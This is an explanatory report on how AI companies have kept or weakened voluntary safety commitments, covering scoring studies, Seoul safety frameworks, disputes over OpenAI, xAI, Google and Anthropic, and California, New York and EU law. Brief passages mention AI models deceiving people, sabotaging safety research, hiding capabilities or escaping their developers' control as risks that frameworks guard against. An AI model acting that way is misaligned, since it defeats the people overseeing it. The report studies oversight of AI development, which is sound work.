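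The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. These six were also the July 2023 signatories without Inflection, so the study can't separate the effect of joining the forum from the effect of signing early. Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence on two of the indicators for sharing information. This accounts for little of the gap, which shrinks from 34 points to 30 if those two indicators are left out for every company.

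Apple, by contrast, had only five months between signing and the cut-off, and some of its zeros look like unfinished work. For example, it had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so. Other zeros are harder to excuse. Apple's technical report described red-teaming without naming the risks the testers had looked for, though naming them would take only a paragraph.

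### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores measure what companies made public, so a company may have scored zero because it did not act, did not disclose what it did, or disclosed it in a document the scorers missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The other 23 indicators therefore test for evidence that no company had promised to provide. A zero on those indicators does not prove that a company broke a promise, but the test was still reasonable because one stated aim of the commitments was to earn the public's trust.

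A point does not prove that a company kept its commitment, either. The researchers gave no credit for intentions alone, so Meta got nothing for planning to detect insider threats. But when a company wrote that it already had a programme or a control, they could not check whether staff used it. Contrary evidence could not lower a score. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers themselves note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

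The standard of proof also varied. Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming because it took part in a public testing event in 2023, before Stable Diffusion 3.5, the model the study judged it on, existed. IBM had hired an outside company to test its Granite models but missed the point because it gave too little detail. Cohere earned the point for reporting limitations because its model card listed the languages the model supports, while OpenAI missed it because its long account of o1's safety problems was not a comprehensive description of the model's limits. Each decision is defensible on its own, but together they suggest that a difference of one or two indicators, such as the one-indicator gap between Anthropic and Google, means very little. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to come from a few debatable decisions.

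The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The scripted search was for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, half a year before anyone signed, and some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce's point for protecting children is based on a document dated 2019, and two of Meta's points, for climate research and AI education, are based on documents dated 2022. The commitments can't have prompted this earlier work, though the companies may well have already been doing what they later promised.

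Even so, Wang and colleagues published a reason for each of their 480 decisions, so a company or a critic can challenge any one of them and recalculate the result, which the HAIP reports do not allow.

### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues want each commitment to state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, if necessary in an appendix to keep the main text readable. The dispute over bug bounties shows why such precision matters, since a single "or" made what the companies had promised different from what the scorers tested.

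They also want commitments to fit the companies that sign them. A promise to guard model weights means little from a company that hardly develops models. Governments could write separate terms for each company or each layer of the supply chain, such as model developers and the businesses that build products on their models. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

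Finally, they want the public to be able to verify what companies do. They suggest a report six months after signing that lists the actions taken under each commitment and identifies which ones the company would not have taken without it. At least eight of the 16 companies had published some account of their conduct, but Wang and colleagues found that these were often vague and came without proof. They single out Anthropic for praise because it kept a web page matching each of its commitments to its actions. They add that such a page shows only how the company understands its promises, not that it has met their standard.

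The HAIP reports suggest that publishing vague reports would achieve little, and a six-month report on a promise to "advance privacy" would probably be just as hard to check.

The White House has since moved away from public verification. Forlini (2026) reported in *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 2026, it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and only the companies invited to take part would know the details. Outsiders could not repeat the 2024 exercise with this scheme because they would have no text to draw the indicators from.

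### Other ways of counting

Some people asked the companies directly. For an article in *MIT Technology Review* on the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, outside reporting of flaws and public reports. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, released emails showing that in December 2024 it asked Amazon for a statement on its progress, to use in a planned report on all signatories. Direct questions can bring out facts that a company never published, but they also let its press office choose which facts to share.

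A later score for all 16 companies is hard to find, so the results describe the end of 2024 and don't cover models released since. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) instead grades voluntary commitments as a form of governance, treating the White House and Seoul promises together. It rates them "failing" on four of six dimensions, including accountability, on the grounds that companies set the terms and revise them on their own. These grades assess how the promises are designed, so they would not improve even if a company kept every promise.

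Before the White House commitments, the philosopher Paul de Laat had searched the web for signs that 24 companies were acting on the AI principles they had endorsed. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), he concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by building software tools and releasing them for others to use, and that the charge of "ethics washing" did not apply to those companies. His method was looser than scoring companies against 30 indicators, so the two studies' results can't be compared as percentages. In both studies, large companies left the most evidence, perhaps because they behave better or just because they have more people to write about what they do.

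The Thomson Reuters Foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, which works with UNESCO, collects information on how companies govern AI, including many that only use the technology. Most of these companies never signed the White House commitments. If a company that did not sign has nothing to disclose, it may be managing AI badly or reporting badly, but it has not broken those commitments.

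## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

Under the White House scheme, companies made promises and academics later had to define what would count as keeping them. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments asked companies to define this themselves, in advance and in public. On the opening day of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify severe risks from its models and what it would do about them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

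The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

### What the companies undertook

The text, which can be read in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company has to:

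- assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one;
- keep improving its ability to do all this;
- assign people and resources to the work;
- report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets;
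- explain what part outsiders play, if any.

The strongest promise is in the fourth item, which commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. The UK government featured this promise prominently in its announcement, in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks.

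Two less prominent sentences matter as much for the disputes that followed. One is a note on thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The other allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. The signatories also reaffirmed nearly the whole White House list, from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges, as current best practice.

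OpenAI's framework shows how such a document is meant to work. The company tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a "High" model. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development. Staff report their test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and senior executives then decide. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board itself may reverse them. But the executives may also decide without the advisory group and may accept whatever risk remains, so the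 framework specifies the procedure much more strictly than the outcome.

### Who published a framework

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), had already released detailed policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and helped to invent this kind of document, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other signatories were slower to publish, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks in September 2024, four months after the summit.

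Magic, NVIDIA, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax signed later, bringing the total to 20 companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracked what each had published.

| What the signatory published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework between the summit and spring 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
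| A draft in February 2025 and a finished version in August | xAI |
| Something else | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At the signing, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France, but Inflection has not published one. Neither Z.ai nor Mistral, whose home country hosted the summit that set the deadline, had one by 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These are the simplest failures under the Seoul commitments, but they have attracted much less attention than the disputes over companies that did publish.

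The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. METR lists a framework or a draft for ten of the 16, so at least four companies that published something on time still fell short in the group's judgement. These included Meta and xAI, which had published a draft. The group gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

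In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. A Carnegie Endowment article discusses how closely these mirror the Seoul text. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". In June 2026 none of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had a published safety framework, so the reviewers and other outsiders had little to examine or compare. Only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Chinese rules already require companies to report unlawful AI content to the authorities, which may partly explain why they publish less.

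### Grading the documents

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all 12 on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept, for example as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage.

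For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary provision. Firm wording scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored governance. Two others checked the results for consistency. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, followed with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

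These figures are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and holds a young industry to practices that aviation took decades to develop. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these provisions would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could reach 75% by copying its peers but the median is 20%. Board committees, risk officers and internal audits are long-established practices, so companies can't claim that nobody knows how to write them into a policy.

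Some of the best provisions may be empty promises, though. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits, and companies outside the leading five earned the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company far from the frontier may find it easier to promise a lot because it faces less pressure to deliver. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place should be treated with some caution.

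The omissions that nearly all the companies shared are more serious. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. All scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. The signatories had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold had been breached, which is very hard when the threshold is described only as "severe" or "unacceptable".

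The promise to stop was the strongest part of the Seoul text, but half of the companies that published a framework carried it over only in part or not at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. METR's two lists have only six companies in common: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere is on neither list.

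As with the White House scores, all of this concerns what companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute tries to look further.

### Two wider indexes

The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already happened, governance and plans for controlling far more capable AI. The institute collected public evidence and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

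Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta had risen from a D, OpenAI had slipped from a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek had fallen from a D. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control far more capable systems.

The experts can choose their own weights, so nobody can recalculate these grades as they could the White House scores. The institute also concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Some indicators measure agreement with a policy, such as whether the company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A very careful company could still refuse to sign that call.

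*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote transparency reports for the index, and the researchers prepared reports for six more. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

Part of this drop in the average score may be due to the test, because the researchers redesigned the indicators for 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had warned that later editions might do this, since most developers already met many of the old indicators. The two averages therefore don't show how much less companies now disclose. The 2025 scores are better for comparing companies with each other, and they vary greatly. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history.

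IBM, the company most open about how it makes its models, is also one of the two signatories that published something other than a framework for severe risks, so it has not written the document it promised in Seoul. A buyer who took the transparency score for a safety score would be badly misled, because a company can be open about its training data and still have no public plan for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

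The two studies that grade safety frameworks agree much better, at least on the five companies that both cover:

| | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

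The order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute similar differences between their ranking and others to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta's text has more concrete threat scenarios, while Google's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" more often. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, because the institute took its framework indicators and much of its evidence from SaferAI. Its experts did their own grading, after several companies had revised their texts, but both studies are based on the same view of what a good framework contains.

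### OpenAI's 20%: a promise apparently broken

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips to train and run models, and its allocation never came close to that share. By then both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI had dissolved the team and folded its work into broader research. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, the *New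 Yorker* put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz in 2024. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later told the *New Yorker* that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which does not address the figure.

This is the clearest case of a broken promise among the four disputes, but it rests on unnamed sources. OpenAI could also argue that the four years run until mid-2027 and that safety research by other teams counts. That defence isn't very persuasive, given that the company closed the team within a year. Outsiders still can't refute it with numbers, because the public never knew how much computing power the 20% represented or how OpenAI would count its use. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing one figure a year.

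### xAI's framework: late, and weaker when it came

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Paris deadline with a draft and set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. It missed that one too. The Midas Project noticed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported the lapse three days later. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging the company to strengthen its draft.

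The same month, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline.

Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft with the final version and found that the text had become weaker, which is a more serious problem than its lateness. The final version dropped the commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. In the draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in August the company wrote only that it "may" do so. The final version also omitted the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including those for cyberattacks, which Grok 4 had already exceeded.

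xAI could reply that a draft is not a promise and that it did keep some numerical thresholds. Its final text describes these, however, as measures that it "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute's experts found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI's public response to the missed deadline was, in effect, the August document, and it contained no explanation for the softer wording. Someone who checked only whether a framework existed would have recorded that xAI had delivered late. The more important change was visible only to readers who had kept the draft.

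### Google's model cards: what counts as a release

Google's disputes depend on a definition. Under both the White House and the Seoul commitments, Google promised to report publicly on what its models can do and where they fail, but neither text set a date for the report.

In March 2025 Google gave users access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that reports a model's tests and limits. It published the card in April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it published cards when a model became generally available. But people could already use the model, and a reader of the original promise is unlikely to have expected an exception for experimental versions.

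A similar dispute arose in early 2026, this time over which model Google had released. Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and answered questions about safety by pointing to the evaluation of an earlier model. When pressed, it added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, this suggests that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that the public had used a frontier model for seven days without being able to read its evaluation.

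The evidence for that is circumstantial, and Google may well have done every test it described. The harm in both episodes comes from the timing, because a card published after the launch can't help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day. Google kept the wording of its promise but applied it to fewer releases, which is harder to call a breach, and easier to repeat, than denying the promise would have been.

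### Anthropic's pause: a promise changed in the open

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The May 2025 version, which Stelling and colleagues scored, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Under this commitment, Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

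Version 3, released in February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, under conditions that depend on its competitors. The company published a long explanation, arguing mainly that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

The older promise was also less absolute than its reputation suggested. The 2025 text already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3 extended this exception a year later.

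The change still drew severe criticism. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the dropped pause. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is good evidence of lost trust, but it adds no new facts about the change.

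In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, but no company has offered to do so first. The institute points out that their offers apply only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under verifiable terms.

### When is it legitimate to revise a framework?

Anthropic's change was unusual mainly because the company made it so openly. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

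There is a good case for letting companies revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to measure most of the risks, and some early thresholds were probably wrong. A company bound to a bad threshold might waste effort on a harmless model. Worse, its staff might be tempted to interpret test results in a way that avoided triggering a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible language suits a document meant for internal learning. Under the Seoul text, companies are expected to revise their frameworks, and when OpenAI signed, its vice-president Anna Makanju particularly praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

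That argument applies to changes that follow from new knowledge about risk. Few people would object to the third version of Google DeepMind's framework adding harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning AI that works against its developers' intentions. But the same revision also made one threshold less precise. The earlier version had set it at a model that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, and the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. The company also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework, which is hard to explain by anything it could have learned about AI. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change.

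Competition is a different kind of reason. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. If others will build the dangerous model anyway, one company's restraint may achieve little, and that company may lose its influence over customers, researchers and governments. This is a serious argument, and a company may sincerely believe it.

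If every company judges its models against those of its competitors, the accepted level of risk can rise with each release. Suppose that each developer may release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After ten releases that each used the full allowance, the accepted level of risk would be about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every release complied with the rule. A fixed limit would have blocked the first release that exceeded it. The percentages are invented, but the third version of Google DeepMind's framework does allow the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models, and Meta's 2025 framework applied its highest threshold only to a model that "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe.

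Companies also knew they had rivals when they promised in 2024 to stop, so the discovery that those rivals won't wait is not new information, as a flaw in their biological tests would be. A promise to stop is only useful if it holds when a company stands to lose by stopping, and the companies had meanwhile enjoyed the credit for making it.

It is harder to decide whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition, which supports the critics. But the clause on revision covers all eight paragraphs, including the one with that promise, and requires only transparency and reasons, which Anthropic gave. On that reading, a signatory could abandon the central promise and still comply if it explained why. This is a natural reading of the text governments wrote, though they presumably didn't intend it.

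The clause at least helps distinguish the four companies. Anthropic met its terms. Google and xAI weakened their texts without clear explanation, and outsiders found the changes only by comparing versions line by line. OpenAI's 20% was never part of a framework, and the company stopped talking about it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of every change with the reason for it. This would take almost no effort and would prevent the unannounced changes that make a later report of full compliance meaningless.

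A log wouldn't stop companies from promising less in the first place. xAI had published at least four versions of its framework by June 2026, and wrote the December 2025 version to comply with a Californian law. Once a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own framework, every precise sentence in it creates legal risk, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer wording such as "may".

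## When a safety promise becomes a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which xAI rewrote its framework to satisfy, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies had voluntarily agreed in Seoul to write, and it penalises developers that break their own frameworks. The European Union has instead tied a voluntary code to its AI Act, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Much older laws against deceiving customers and investors may also cover safety promises that companies made with no AI law in mind.

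A company that lies about its safety work risks a penalty under any of these laws, but the laws differ considerably in how they treat omissions.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

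The framework has to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its own models. The company must describe its approach to each, but the law sets no minimum standard. Larkfield, the invented developer, would probably cover outside assessment by writing that it asks outsiders to assess its models "where useful". If it wrote instead that outsiders assess every model two weeks before launch, it would have to make sure they did.

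SB 53 also settles part of the argument over Google's late model cards. A large developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls the version. Under this rule, Google would have struggled to defend publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card after users had access, if the model was large enough to be covered. Its best defence would have been an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Updates such as Deep Think could still cause disputes, because each company sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

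The law bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's catastrophic risks, how it manages them and whether it follows its own framework, except for statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. It deals with omissions mainly by listing what companies must publish, so a model report without a summary of the test results breaks the law even if every sentence in it is true. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. These duties don't cover promises on other matters, such as discrimination or the climate.

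When a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is close to the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted, and it would have forced xAI to explain its softer wording. But the 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and give its reasons four weeks later.

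Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and limited some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

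Outsiders often can't see a breach, so whistleblower protection may matter more than the fine. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An employee can therefore report that the company never ran a promised test, which readers could not learn from the published documents.

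### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version was much tougher. Legislators then adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The attorney general can seek these penalties for missing documents as well as false statements, according to the penalty clause quoted in a later New York State Senate bill. The required contents of a model report, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, match California's almost word for word.

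New York supervises developers more strictly than California does. Developers in New York must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days if the incident poses no imminent danger to life. The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file disclosure statements with this office, which can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for such a company, but the office can impose them without a lawsuit.

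The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Like the OECD's brand, a listing will show that a company submitted a form. Unlike the OECD's form, this one is mandatory for large developers in New York.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's response.

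The group argued that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex was illegal because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to the group, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

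OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests, and the judgement of staff including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

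Both steps of that defence can be challenged. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) does little to help the company's case, since its introduction promotes the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This doesn't prove the allegation, because a model can work on a long task under supervision without being able to manage alone for days, but a reader could reasonably wonder where OpenAI drew the line between the two.

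SB 53's good-faith exemption and its rule on changing a framework would both matter in court. The exemption covers statements but, as worded, does not cover a failure to comply with the framework. If a judge decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it didn't might excuse its statement that it had complied, but not the missing safeguards. If the "clarification" materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework with a justification within 30 days, and a passage in one model's safety report might not be enough.

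The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there has apparently been no public ruling since. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different episode and on different legal grounds. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a watchdog can use a company's own framework against it, but it is still unclear whether the state will act when the wording is arguable.

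### The EU's code of practice

In Europe, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, in addition to anything their own frameworks require. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document their models for regulators and customers. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

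The Act states these duties only briefly. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, spells them out in three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the office a report on each such model, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

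The public gets less information than the regulator, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So a signatory could tell the regulator about a failed test and leave it out of its public documents without breaking the code.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs may rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and it takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not provide a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions. Only official European standards give companies a legal presumption of compliance, and signing does not help a company that then ignores the code.

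Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller firms signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Mistral signed the code but had published no framework under the Seoul commitments by June 2026. If one of its models counts as a systemic risk, the code requires the company to write a framework and give it to the AI Office. A framework could therefore exist without appearing on the company's website.

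Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information. In practice, the code will probably serve as the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

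Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of $2 billion, its maximum fine would be $60 million. To match that, California would have to prove 60 violations and get the full penalty for each.

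During the preceding year, the Commission had promised to be lenient with signatories still putting the code into practice. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how strict it will be.

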